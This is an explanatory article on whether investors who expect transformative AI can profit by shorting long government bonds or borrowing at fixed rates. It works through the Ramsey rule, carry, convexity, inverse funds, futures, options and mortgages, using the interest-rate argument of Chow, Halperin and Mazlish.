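# Whether investors confident in transformative AI can profit by betting against long bonds

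## Long bonds, real interest rates and why transformative AI might raise them

The interest rate investors demand on a 30-year government bond depends partly on what they expect the world to be like by the time it is repaid. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, researchers with backgrounds in economics, argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term interest rates would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI within a few decades. Transformative AI here means AI that causes a change as large as the industrial revolution, through explosive economic growth, human extinction or both. The argument implies that anyone confident that such AI is near, and that other investors have missed it, should be able to profit by betting that long-term rates will rise, which would lower the prices of long-term government bonds.

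### Bonds, yields and inflation

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The buyer receives fixed interest payments until a set date, the bond's maturity, and then receives the face value. A long bond is a government bond with at least 20 years left to maturity, here usually the 30-year US Treasury. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to maturity.

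A bond's price and yield move in opposite directions because its payments are fixed. A 30-year bond with a face value of $1,000 that pays $50 a year yields 5% at a price of $1,000. If the government starts selling new 30-year bonds that pay $60 a year, nobody will pay $1,000 for the old one, so its price will fall to about $862, where it also yields 6%. If yields fell to 4% instead, its price would rise to about $1,173. For a bond with only one year left, the same move from 5% to 6% lowers the price by less than 1%, because the owner misses out on only one year of better interest. This is why people who want to bet on interest rates usually choose long bonds.

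The yields in this example are nominal, which means they are not adjusted for inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a lender who earns 5% gains only about 2.5% in purchasing power. The argument about AI concerns the real interest rate, which is the nominal rate adjusted for expected inflation.

To calculate real interest rates, economists long had to estimate expected inflation, which can't be observed directly, and subtract it from nominal yields. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) give an example of how inaccurate these estimates can be in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the working paper that grew out of their post. In September 2023, a simple statistical forecast based on past inflation would have put inflation over the coming year at 3.7%, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A one-point error is large when the real rate is only one or two percent.

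Inflation-linked bonds mostly avoid the problem. The US government has sold them since 1997 as Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS. Their principal rises and falls with the consumer price index, so their yield is already a real one. At maturity, the Treasury pays the adjusted or the original principal, whichever is greater, according to FRED's *30-Year 1.0% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Bond, Due 2/15/2049*. TIPS yields are an imperfect measure of real rates because TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries and buyers want some compensation for uncertainty about future real rates, but Chow and colleagues judge these distortions to be smaller than the errors from guessing at inflation.

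### The Ramsey rule

What determines the real rate over several decades? The standard starting point in macroeconomics is a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption, both over the same period. ρ (rho) measures how heavily people discount the future, both because they are impatient and because they may not live to see it. σ (sigma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If σ = 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much value from an extra dollar.

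The rule comes from weighing what a dollar would buy a household today against the 1 + r dollars it would get later by saving it. The household values the later dollars less if it expects to be richer by then, and not at all if it expects to be dead. The interest rate settles where savers value the two options equally.

If people expect to become much richer, they will want to save less or borrow against their future wealth, because extra money will matter much less to them later than it does now. But a whole society cannot consume next decade's output today, so the interest rate has to rise until people are again willing to lend. Expecting extinction also raises the rate, because there is no point in saving for a year in which no one will be alive to spend the money. In the formula, expected wealth raises g and the risk of death raises ρ.

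With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, ordinary growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%. The usual benchmark for explosive growth, which Chow and colleagues take from the researcher Tom Davidson, is 30% a year. At that pace, the formula gives a real rate of 31%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% chance each year that humanity dies out, the rate rises from 3% to roughly 8%.

These numbers depend on σ, about which economists disagree widely. The usual estimates that Chow and colleagues cite correspond to values between 0.5 and 5. (Their working paper uses σ for the inverse of this quantity, so its formula looks different.) Even at 0.5, 30% growth adds 15 percentage points to the real rate, far beyond anything in the modern record.

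The formula also assumes that people know the growth rate for certain. When they don't, it needs another term, which is −½σ²Var if uncertainty about growth is normally distributed (bell-shaped), where Var is the variance of growth. This term lowers the rate, because people who fear a bad outcome save as a precaution. In normal times the effect is tiny. With σ = 1 and a standard deviation of two percentage points, the rate falls by 0.02 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, which is perhaps not absurd for a technology that might or might not remake the economy, it falls by 4.5 points. So AI would not necessarily raise rates, and some economists have built models in which it lowers them.

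### What rates would be if investors expected transformative AI

To apply the Ramsey rule to actual markets, Chow and colleagues needed probabilities for when transformative AI might arrive. They took these from Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI by comparing trends in computing power with estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. Her 2022 update had a median date of 2040. A smoothed version of her forecast gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving in each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. If it arrives, they assume a 15% probability that it is unaligned, meaning that it pursues goals at odds with human ones, and that everyone then dies. The 15% figure was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has since closed. In the other 85% of cases, growth jumps to 30% a year. Until transformative AI arrives, the economy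 grows by 1.8% a year, and ρ and σ are 1% and 1 as before.

In this model, the 30-year real rate is 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% under the Cotra probabilities. The actual US 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had been below zero in March of that year.

The extra three points come almost entirely from the chance that no transformative AI arrives before the bond matures, which is about 37% once the yearly probabilities are compounded. In the other 63% of cases, the bondholder is either dead or, unless the AI came only shortly before maturity, so rich that the repayment hardly matters. A buyer today should therefore pay only a little more than 37% of what the bond would be worth in a world without AI. Over 30 years, that discount adds about three percentage points to the annual yield. As a rule of thumb, the real rate rises by roughly the yearly probability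 of transformative AI.

This also accounts for a result that looks strange at first. When Chow and colleagues varied the share of cases in which the AI is unaligned from zero to 100%, the 30-year rate moved only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Utopia and extinction are about equally bad for the value of a bond. Timelines, on the other hand, make a very large difference:

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
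|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (the Cotra forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032, same yearly chance after that | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027, same yearly chance after that | 13.0 |

The last two rows show ten-year and five-year timelines as seen from the end of 2022. Real rates had never gone above 5% in the data used, so the authors concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines. They were more cautious about longer ones, and the table supports that caution, because a rise of half a point or one point is well within the range that inflation scares and changes in central bank policy routinely produce.

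The model overestimates the level of interest rates, putting the rate without AI at 2.8% when the actual rate was 1.6%. The authors attribute this error to the model's simplicity, particularly its lack of precautionary saving, and base their argument on the difference between the scenarios. That seems fair for the short timelines, where the predicted rise is many times larger than the error. For a 20% chance by 2043, the error is about as large as the predicted rise, so the model can't really distinguish such a forecast from no forecast at all.

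### How good the evidence is

The theory is useful here only if real interest rates do follow growth expectations. The original post supports this with scatter plots for the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, in which higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to go with higher growth over the following 10 to 20 years. The post acknowledges that the periods overlap, that the four economies move together, and that such a correlation doesn't establish a cause.

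The November 2023 working paper was largely an attempt to improve on the earlier post. Chow and colleagues added professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries, adjusted for the risk of government default, and used bursts of valuable patents to identify changes in growth expectations that interest rates had not caused. They report that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. They also worked through a wider set of economic models and listed some in which this relationship fails, such as those where people care only about how much they consume relative to others, or where a stream of new products keeps an extra dollar valuable however rich everyone gets. The paper's outline has no section for the timeline calculation, the most quotable part of the post.

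By December 2024 the paper had a new title, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and its abstract had narrowed from asset prices in general to interest rates. The June 2026 version keeps the central claim, which Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), writing on the natural rate of interest, summarise as saying that either rapid growth or a rogue AI would raise long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi, in the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, highlight the paper's finding that medium-term real rates correlate with both expected and realised growth across countries, and note that it allows for uncertainty about AI to lower rates. Over three and a half years, the theory has hardly changed, the evidence on growth has become much stronger, and the paper has become more explicit about the conditions under which rates would not rise, which are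 now collected in an appendix.

No country in these samples has grown at close to 30% a year for a decade, so applying their results to explosive growth relies on theory. There is even less evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on interest rates and existential risk, so they used studies of individuals instead. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy there. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings are consistent with the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but neither is about economy-wide interest rates.

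### The fork

If the theory is right and real rates are low, Chow and colleagues see two possibilities. The first, which they lean towards, is that investors have it about right and transformative AI is probably decades away. The efficient market hypothesis would suggest this, since it holds that prices reflect available information so well that no one should expect to beat them systematically. The second is that investors are badly underestimating AI. In that case real rates are too low, and there is money to be made by betting against long bonds or borrowing cheaply now. They roughly estimated that $1 trillion was at stake in the US Treasury market alone.

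Yields have risen since then. The nominal 30-year Treasury yield was 5.27% on 21 August 2026, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, a Federal Reserve series. According to the inflation-indexed series in ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, the real 30-year yield averaged 2.66% in April 2026, about one point more than at the end of 2022. In the model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add roughly one point, but the rise could have other causes. A 2026 Reuters column attributed one month's bond market jitters partly to an oil shock and perhaps more to the scale of spending on AI infrastructure, which can raise rates even if nobody expects explosive growth. A real yield of 2.66% is also less than half of the 5.9% that the Cotra probabilities imply.

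The dilemma is therefore as sharp as it was in 2023. But low yields are evidence against near-term transformative AI only if the investors who expect it, who may be a small minority, can profit from trading on that belief and move the price by doing so. If the trade is too expensive to hold for years, or pays out only once money no longer matters, they could be entirely right about AI and yields would stay where they are.

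## How a short position in long bonds makes and loses money

The simplest way to bet on higher long-term yields is to short long bonds. An investor borrows a long bond, sells it, and hopes to buy it back later for less. Keeping the position open costs money, so the result depends on how far and how quickly yields rise.

### The steps of a short sale

The 30-year Treasury yielded 5.39% on 4 December 2026, according to *美國11月就業爆冷減少6千人 公債殖利率週五全面走低* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese report on that day's bond market. Suppose a hedge fund shorts $1 million of 30-year bonds that have this yield and trade at face value.

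1. The hedge fund borrows the bonds from a pension fund and sells them to another investor for $1 million.
2. It hands the $1 million to the pension fund as collateral. The pension fund pays interest on this cash at roughly the overnight rate, which comes to $40,200 a year at 4.02%.
3. The Treasury now pays the coupons to the new owner of the bonds. The pension fund still expects the same income, so the hedge fund has to pay it $53,900 a year.
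4. The hedge fund also pays a fee for the loan of the bonds. At 0.2% a year, which is an assumption, the fee is $2,000.
5. To close the trade, the hedge fund buys the same bonds in the market, returns them and gets its $1 million back.

If yields rise by one percentage point over a year, the hedge fund can buy the bonds back for about $870,000, making roughly $130,000 before costs. If yields fall by one point, it loses about $165,000.

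The overnight rate in step 2 is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which tracks the cost of overnight loans against Treasury collateral. It was 4.02% on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *SOFR at 4.02%; January 2027 Hike Priced at 59.5%* (2026). This is probably a little above its normal level, since a large Treasury settlement helped push it over 4% at the end of November (Cloud Y, *Fed Standing Repo Usage Hits Highest Since December 2025*, 2026).

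Small investors may get much worse terms. If the broker keeps all the interest on the sale proceeds, the yearly cost rises from under 2% to nearly 6%, and most of the results calculated below become much less attractive.

### What it costs to wait

What a position earns or costs over time if yields do not change is its carry. For a short position in long bonds, carry is usually negative. The yearly cost, as a share of the position, is approximately:

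cost = (y − s) + f + D × m

y is the bond's yield, s is the short-term interest rate and f is the borrowing fee. The last term comes from the bond's ageing. D is the bond's duration, the approximate percentage fall in its price when its yield rises by one percentage point, and m is how much its yield drops as it gets one year closer to maturity.

The ageing term arises because a 30-year bond becomes a 29-year bond after a year, and investors usually accept slightly lower yields on shorter bonds. The 10-year Treasury yielded 5.05% on the same day in December, 0.34 percentage points less than the 30-year. If yields rise evenly between those two maturities, a 29-year bond yields 0.017 points less than a 30-year one. That drop in yield raises the bond's price by about 0.25%, and the short seller has to buy it back at the higher price.

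Duration can be calculated exactly for a bond that trades at face value and pays interest twice a year. With 30 years left, it is:

D = (1 − (1 + y/2)^−60) / y

At a yield of 5.39% this gives 14.8, almost the same as the figure from actual trading. On 25 November, the 30-year yield fell by 0.058 points and the bond's price rose by 28/32 to 102 4/32, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). The price therefore rose by 0.86%, or 14.9% for each point of yield.

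Putting the numbers together, the hedge fund pays 1.37% for the gap between the bond's yield and the overnight rate, 0.2% for the borrowing fee and 0.25% for ageing, about 1.8% a year in total. Dividing by the duration gives the rise in yields it needs to break even:

1.8 / 14.8 = 0.12 percentage points a year

The fee and the ageing term are the least certain numbers here. If the yield curve is flat between 20 and 30 years, ageing costs nothing at first, and the break-even rise falls to about 0.11 points.

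An eighth of a point a year is small compared with how far long yields move in a normal month. The 30-year bond traded at 98 15/32 on 13 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). Eight trading days later its price was 3.7% higher, so anyone short over that period lost as much as two years of carry. In the first year or so, whether the trade makes money depends mostly on which way yields move.

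The cost grows the longer the position is held. An investor who keeps it open for ten years, moving into a new 30-year bond each year, needs yields to rise by about 1.2 percentage points to break even. In the model by Chow and colleagues, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises yields by slightly less than that, 1.1 points. If other investors took a decade to adopt that forecast, the short seller would make no money despite having correctly predicted that they would adopt it.

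The cost also changes with monetary policy. At the start of December, investors fully expected the Federal Reserve to raise its policy rate by 0.25 points on 9 December and by 0.78 points in total by mid-2027, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). If the overnight rate rose by that total and long yields did not change, the yearly cost would fall from 1.8% to about 1%, and the rise in yields needed to break even would fall to 0.07 points. Carry can be positive when short-term rates are above long-term ones, as they were in January 2023, when the original post appeared.

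Shorter bonds have a smaller gap between their yield and the overnight rate, but their prices also respond less to changes in yields, which outweighs the benefit of the smaller gap. Counting only the yield gap, a short position in 30-year Treasuries breaks even if yields rise by 0.09 percentage points a year. The break-even rise is 0.13 points for the 10-year bond and 0.43 points for the two-year note, which yielded 4.83%. Long bonds are therefore the cheapest way to bet on a given rise in yields, as long as yields rise by similar amounts at all maturities.

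### Convexity and the limit on gains

Duration gives a good estimate of a bond's price change only when the change in yield is small. A short seller who expected yields to rise by three percentage points might multiply by a duration of 14.6 and expect a gain of 44%, but the actual gain would be about 32%. The difference is due to convexity, the curvature in the relationship between price and yield, which makes a bond's price fall by less than the duration estimate when yields rise a lot.

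The table below shows the effect for a 30-year bond that starts at face value with a yield of 5.5%, close to the current level. The figures are for an immediate change in yields, so they include no carry.

| New yield | Change in price predicted by duration | Actual change in price |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | +44% | +63% |
| 4.5% | +15% | +16% |
| 6.5% | −15% | −13% |
| 8.5% | −44% | −32% |
| 10.5% | −73% | −45% |
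| 15.5% | −146% | −64% |
| 31% | −373% | −82% |

Each further percentage-point rise in yields earns the short seller less than the last. The first lowers the price by 13% of face value, the second by 11% and the third by 9%. This is partly because the price has already fallen, so the same percentage drop is a smaller amount. Higher yields also shrink the value of distant payments most, so more of the price comes from the next few coupons, whose value is less sensitive to interest rates.

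The last row uses the real interest rate that the Ramsey rule gives if growth of 30% a year were certain. Even if yields rose to 31%, someone who had shorted $100 of bonds would make only $82. However high yields rise, the short seller can't make more than the $100 for which the bonds sold. Someone who buys shares in a company that benefits from AI can make many times the initial stake, but a short seller of bonds can't do this without borrowing or repeatedly adding to the position.

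Convexity also makes losses larger. If yields fall by three points, the short seller loses 63% of the position, about twice what a three-point rise would earn. If yields fell to zero, the price would rise to 265, the sum of all remaining payments, and the short seller would lose 165%. The asymmetry is already visible for a one-point change in yields.

Bond yields will reprice if enough investors come to expect transformative AI, and these numbers show how likely that must be for the short seller to break even. Suppose that each year yields jump by three points with probability p and otherwise stay where they are. The short seller gains 32% if yields jump and loses 1.8% if they don't, so the position breaks even on average when p is about 5%, or one chance in 19 each year. This is the probability that *other investors change their minds*, which may be a good deal lower than the probability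 of transformative AI. The calculation also ignores the risk of the position, for which most investors would want some compensation.

### Inflation and the choice of bond

The theory is about real interest rates, but the price of an ordinary Treasury also falls when investors expect more inflation, so a short position in it is partly a bet on inflation. A short seller might make money from an oil shock unrelated to AI. But if AI made goods much cheaper to produce, real rates might rise by three percentage points while expected inflation fell by two. Nominal yields would then rise by only one point, and the short position would gain 13%, much less than a pure bet on real rates would have earned.

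Shorting inflation-linked bonds removes this problem. Chow and colleagues suggested doing so through LTPZ, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds long-term TIPS. An ETF's shares trade like a company's, so an investor can borrow and sell them as they would a bond.

The 30-year TIPS yield was 3.31% on 3 December 2026, according to 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a Chinese market report. Someone who shorts TIPS owes this real yield and must also cover the increase in the bonds' principal as consumer prices rise. At an overnight rate of 4.02%, the yearly cost before fees and ageing is:

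3.31% + inflation − 4.02%

On the same day, the gap between the nominal and real 30-year yields was 2.1 points, roughly the inflation rate at which the two kinds of bond would return the same amount. If inflation matches that rate, shorting TIPS costs about 1.4% a year, as much as shorting ordinary Treasuries. If inflation is 3.5%, it costs 2.8%. Inflation that high is a real possibility. In October, the Federal Reserve's chairman acknowledged that inflation had run above the Fed's target for close to six years (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*).

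Long TIPS have the advantage that their prices are more sensitive to yields, because real yields are lower than nominal ones and more of the bond's value therefore lies in its distant payments. A new 30-year TIPS at 3.31% has a duration of about 19, so with inflation of 2.1% its real yield needs to rise by only 0.07 points a year to cover the basic carry. But borrowing TIPS tends to cost more than borrowing ordinary Treasuries, and real yields can fall well below zero. Chow and colleagues give the example of a 50-year inflation-linked bond that Britain sold in autumn 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%. Anyone who was short such bonds as yields fell to that level would have lost a great deal.

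A central bank can make a short position in either kind of bond lose money by holding yields down. If the Fed bought enough long Treasuries to stop their yields from rising during an AI boom, a short position in them would keep losing money. If expected inflation also rose, real yields would fall, and a short position in TIPS would lose even more.

### Inverse funds and the daily reset

Many small investors can't easily borrow bonds or don't want to, but they can buy an inverse fund, which does the shorting for them. Chow and colleagues mention three that bet against Treasuries with more than 20 years to maturity. TBF aims for the opposite of the bonds' return, TBT for twice that and TTT for three times that. An investor in any of them can lose at most the amount invested.

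These targets apply to a single day. At the end of each day, the fund adjusts its position so that the next day's return will again be the right multiple. Over longer periods, returns can differ greatly from the stated multiple.

In an exaggerated example, bond prices rise by 10% one day and fall back to where they started the next, a drop of 9.1%. Someone who shorted bonds before the first day and left the position alone has lost nothing. But TBF falls from 100 to 90 and then rises by 9.1% to 98.2. TBT and TTT, also starting at 100, end at 94.5 and 89.1. After bond prices rise, each fund has less money and has to cut its short position, so it earns less when prices fall again.

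To see how this adds up, let x be the fund's multiple (−3 for TTT) and R the bonds' return on a given day. The fund's return that day is xR. Its logarithmic return, which can be added up over days, is about xR − ½x²R². If the multiple held over long periods, the logarithmic return would be x times that of the bonds, or about xR − ½xR². Subtracting one from the other gives:

daily shortfall = ½(x² − x)R²

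Over a year, the squares of the daily returns add up to σ², the square of the bonds' annual volatility. (This σ is not the one in the Ramsey rule.) The yearly shortfall is then σ² for TBF, 3σ² for TBT and 6σ² for TTT. At 15% volatility, or typical daily price changes of a little under 1%, TTT loses about 13.5% a year to the daily reset. At 10% volatility, it loses 6%. Both losses are larger than the carry.

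The daily reset can also increase gains, which critics of these funds often leave out. If bond prices fall steadily, the fund adds to its short position after each good day. If a three-percentage-point rise in yields lowered bond prices by 32% in one day, a triple short position would earn 97%. If the same fall were spread over many days, with little movement in the other direction, the position would earn about 224% before costs. So the daily reset partly removes the limit that convexity places on gains, but only if yields rise fairly smoothly and soon.

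The next table combines these effects for a fund like TTT. It uses current interest rates and the bond with a starting yield of 5.5%, and it includes carry and an assumed management fee of 1% a year. The last column shows what the investor would have earned by holding cash at the overnight rate.

| When yields have risen by three points | Fund, 10% volatility | Fund, 15% volatility | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
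| After 1 year | +200% | +178% | +4% |
| After 5 years | +121% | +52% | +22% |
| After 10 years | +51% | −29% | +48% |
| Not within 10 years (yields end unchanged) | −53% | −78% | +48% |

The fund is very good for an investor who expects a repricing within a year or two, but a poor choice for one who expects it within ten years. With volatility of 15%, the investor with the ten-year horizon could correctly predict a three-percentage-point rise in yields and still lose more than a quarter of their money.

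### Futures and options

Professional investors more often use Treasury futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a bond at a fixed price on a later date. A seller of futures doesn't have to borrow any bonds, so there is no borrowing fee to pay. The carry is still there, because the futures price already allows for it. If a bond costs 100 today, yields 5.39% and can be financed at 4.02%, a contract for delivery in a year should trade at about:

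100 + 4.02 − 5.39 = 98.63

The seller of a futures contract agrees to receive 98.63 for a bond now worth 100. If yields don't change, the futures price rises towards the bond's price as delivery approaches, and the seller loses the same 1.37 that a short seller would have paid in carry. In practice most contracts run for only a few months, and investors replace them as they expire.

Futures let an investor make a large bet with little money up front. The exchange requires margin, which is collateral that the investor has to top up when the position loses money. For long Treasuries, margin is typically a small percentage of the bonds' value. An investor with $100,000 who sold futures on $500,000 of bonds would make 162% from an immediate three-point rise in yields. But a fall of 1.2 points, from 5.5% to 4.3%, would lose the entire $100,000, and the broker would close the position before that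 if the investor couldn't provide more margin. The 30-year yield rose from 4.632% to 5.664% between February and October 2026, so a move of about that size within a year is quite possible.

Investors can limit their losses by buying put options on Treasury futures or bond ETFs. A put gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a set date, and the owner can lose no more than the price of the option, known as the premium. Banks and large funds also trade swaptions, which are options to enter an interest rate swap (an agreement to exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones). A swaption that lets its owner pay today's fixed rate becomes valuable if rates rise, much like a put on bonds.

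For example, a one-year put might have a strike price of 87, about where the bond would trade if its yield rose by one point. If volatility is 15%, the standard option-pricing formula gives a premium of about 1.5% of the bond's face value. Real premiums may well be higher, since sellers often charge extra for protection against large moves. If yields rise by three points during the year, the bond falls to 68 and the put pays 19, about 13 times its cost. If yields fall by three points, the put's owner loses the 1.5 premium, while a short seller would lose 63.

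A put option that pays off if yields rise by more than a point looks much better than a short sale for a similar yearly cost, but it expires. Suppose yields rise by 0.3 points every year for ten years. A short seller makes money in most of those years, but a buyer of these puts loses the premium every time, because yields never rise by a full point within one contract. Buying puts is therefore a bet that yields will rise suddenly. Longer options reduce this problem but cost more, and few investors can buy liquid ones that last a decade.

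| Instrument | Yearly cost if yields stand still | Largest possible loss | Higher expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sale of a 30-year Treasury | About 1.8% of the position | Can exceed the value of the position | Helps |
| Short sale of a TIPS fund (LTPZ) | About 1.4% plus fees if inflation is 2.1% | Can exceed the value of the position | No direct effect, but actual inflation adds to the cost |
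| TBF | Carry, management fee and about 2% from the daily reset | Amount invested | Helps |
| TBT and TTT | Two or three times the carry, management fee and about 7% or 14% from the daily reset | Amount invested | Helps |
| Treasury futures | About 1.6% of the position, through the futures price | Can exceed the margin paid | Helps |
| One-year put with a strike of 87 | About 1.5% of face value | Premium | Helps if yields rise far enough before expiry |

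The figures for the daily reset assume volatility of 15%.

### The estimate of $1 trillion

Chow and colleagues used two rough estimates to support their claim that a large profit was available. The first covers the whole Treasury market. At the start of 2023, private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries with an average duration of about four. A rise of three percentage points in all yields would lower their value by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to maturity would account for 55% of that loss. Chow and colleagues assumed that only the yields on these longer bonds would rise, and rounded the resulting loss down to $1 trillion.

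The calculation leaves out convexity, as the post acknowledges. For a 30-year bond yielding about 4%, as such bonds did at the time, a three-point rise in yields lowers the price by about 37%, compared with the 52% calculated from duration alone. A similar correction lowers the estimate to somewhere above $800 billion, which makes little difference to an order-of-magnitude argument.

The trillion dollars is the loss that all private holders of long Treasuries would suffer together if yields rose. To collect that much, short sellers would have to sell a quantity of bonds equal to the entire stock at today's prices, and nobody could sell that many without pushing yields up along the way. If prices fell steadily as they sold, their average sale price would be halfway between the old and new prices, and they would earn about half as much.

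Short sellers would also have to pay to hold their positions while they waited. A 55% share of the market's sensitivity corresponds to roughly $2.5 trillion of bonds with a duration of 15. At 1.8% a year, shorting them all would cost about $45 billion annually, so 18 years of waiting would use up the corrected profit. The estimate is best read as the size of the pricing error if the theory were right and investors were wrong. That is arguably enough for the post's argument, because even 1% of such an error is a strong incentive for a hedge fund. But the estimate doesn't show how much any investor could expect to make after costs.

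### The estimate of 162%

For their second estimate, which was for TTT, Chow and colleagues multiplied a three-point rise in yields by 18, the duration of the fund's bonds, and then by the fund's leverage of three to get a "mouth-watering" return of 162%. They made a similar calculation for LTPZ, whose duration of 20 implied a fall of 60%. Convexity again makes the gains smaller. An inflation-linked bond with LTPZ's duration and the real yield of late 2022 would fall by about 43%.

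The post's 162% estimate for TTT leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Convexity lowers the gain, while the fund's practice of adding to its short position as bond prices fall raises it. At current rates, the fund would return about 162% if the three-point rise took between one and a half and three years, depending on volatility, so the estimate is a good one for a fairly quick repricing.

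Commenters on the post objected that the return was unremarkable. A gain of 162% over ten years is about 10% a year, roughly what the stock market has earned over long periods, before accounting for the chance of being wrong. One commenter pointed out that TTT had lost about 85% over the previous decade. Long-term yields ended that decade somewhat higher than they began it, so most of the loss must have come from the daily reset and other costs.

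Others replied that the objectors had confused duration with waiting time. Duration is measured in years for technical reasons, but the price of a bond with a duration of 18 reacts immediately to a change in yields. If investors changed their minds about AI next year, the fund would make its 162% next year. This reply is correct, so the 162% can't be converted into a yearly return without assuming when repricing will happen. Spread over five years, it is 21% a year.

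The objection still holds for the ten-year version of the trade. If an investor thinks TTT is equally likely to gain 162% or lose 80% over the next ten years, the average result is a gain of 41%, or 3.5% a year, which is less than cash earns now. The 162% figure is also too high if yields take ten years to rise. With volatility of 10%, the fund would gain about 51% even if the rise were certain, hardly more than the 48% from cash. A plain short sale equal in size to the investor's capital would gain roughly 62%, but most of that would be interest on the investor's own money. The bet on AI would add only about 14 percentage points over the ten years.

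## Borrowing at long fixed rates instead of shorting

A household that takes out a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage has in effect sold a bond. It gets a lump sum now and owes fixed payments for 30 years. If interest rates rise, the household gains as a short seller does, because it keeps paying the old rate while new borrowers pay more.

A short seller has to leave the sale proceeds as collateral, but a borrower can spend the loan immediately. If transformative AI then kills everyone, or makes everyone so rich that the repayments are trivial, the borrower will have used the money at almost no cost. Chow and colleagues point out that borrowing works even if bond yields never move before AI arrives.

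But the borrower has to spend the money. Someone who keeps it in the bank to repay the loan is again betting that yields will rise, and pays more than a short seller to do so, because households borrow at much higher rates than the government does.

### The highest rate worth paying

Suppose someone borrows $1 for a year at an interest rate r, and there is a probability h that by the end of the year the debt no longer matters to them. On average, they give up (1 − h)(1 + r) dollars that matter. Let r₀ be the highest rate they would accept if there were no such risk. They are indifferent about borrowing when:

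(1 − h)(1 + r) = 1 + r₀

or

1 + r = (1 + r₀) / (1 − h)

Chow and colleagues give an extreme example in which humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct next year and the borrower's income otherwise stays the same. With h = 50% and r₀ = 0, the formula gives 1 / 0.5 = 2, so any interest rate below 100% is worth paying. At a rate of 0%, someone who borrows $10 repays $5 on average.

With h = 5% and r₀ = 2%, the break-even rate is 1.02 / 0.95 − 1, or about 7.4%. When h and r₀ are both small, the break-even rate is roughly their sum.

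If h is the same every year, the formula also holds for longer loans, whatever the repayment schedule. The probability that a payment due in year t will matter is (1 − h)^t, which has the same effect as discounting the payment at a higher annual rate. The original post models the bond market with the same reasoning, but here a single borrower applies it, while the lender charges a rate that ignores AI.

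h should be the borrower's estimate of the probability that the debt will stop mattering to them, not of the probability of transformative AI. If AI made shareholders extremely rich but left most other people's finances unchanged, those people would still owe their mortgage payments.

### What loans cost now

The average US 30-year fixed mortgage rate was 7.21% on 3 December 2026, according to figures from the mortgage company Freddie Mac cited in *Mortgage rates hold at 7.21% as Fed decision looms next week* (Once, 2026). With monthly compounding, this comes to 7.45% a year. Bond prices imply inflation of 2.1%, so the real cost is about 5.2%. Someone with h = 5% and r₀ = 2% should be willing to pay 7.4% in real terms, so the mortgage is cheap for them.

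The formula can also be turned around to give the lowest h at which a loan is worth taking:

h = 1 − (1 + r₀) / (1 + r)

The table shows this for several ways of raising money, with a real r₀ of 2%. The 15-year mortgage rate is from the Associated Press's *Mortgage rates remain near 2026 high as 30-year rate stays at 7.21%* (2026). The rates for personal loans and credit cards are assumptions, and actual rates vary a lot between borrowers.

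| Source of money | Quoted rate | Real yearly cost | Lowest h at which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending savings held in 30-year TIPS | 3.31% (real) | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 15-year fixed mortgage | 6.5% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 30-year fixed mortgage | 7.21% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| Unsecured personal loan | 12% | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Credit card | 22% | 21.8% | 16.3% |

A 30-year mortgage therefore requires a yearly probability of about 3%, close to the Cotra forecast. If the probabilities in that forecast applied from the start of 2027, and every arrival of transformative AI made debts irrelevant, the payments on a $400,000 mortgage would have a present value of about $404,000. Someone who accepts the forecast should be almost indifferent between taking out the mortgage and not borrowing.

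Much of the hurdle comes from the lender's margin. The 10-year Treasury yield, which mortgage lenders use as a benchmark, was 5.10% on the same day, about two percentage points below the mortgage rate. If households could borrow at 5.10%, an h of 1% would be enough. The argument that long-term interest rates are too low is about the government's borrowing rate, which no household can get.

### Mortgages

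A fixed-rate mortgage is probably the best version of this trade that most people can get. As long as the borrower keeps paying, the lender can't demand more collateral if interest rates or house prices fall. An investor short Treasury futures might have to close the position after a bad month, but a homeowner can wait decades for rates to rise.

US mortgages also usually let the borrower repay early. If rates fall, the homeowner can pay off the old loan with a new one at the lower rate and lose little beyond the fees, while a short seller has no such protection. When mortgage rates briefly fell to 5.98% in late February 2026, refinancing a $400,000 loan from 7.21% would have saved about $325 a month. Lenders do charge a higher interest rate in exchange for the right to repay early.

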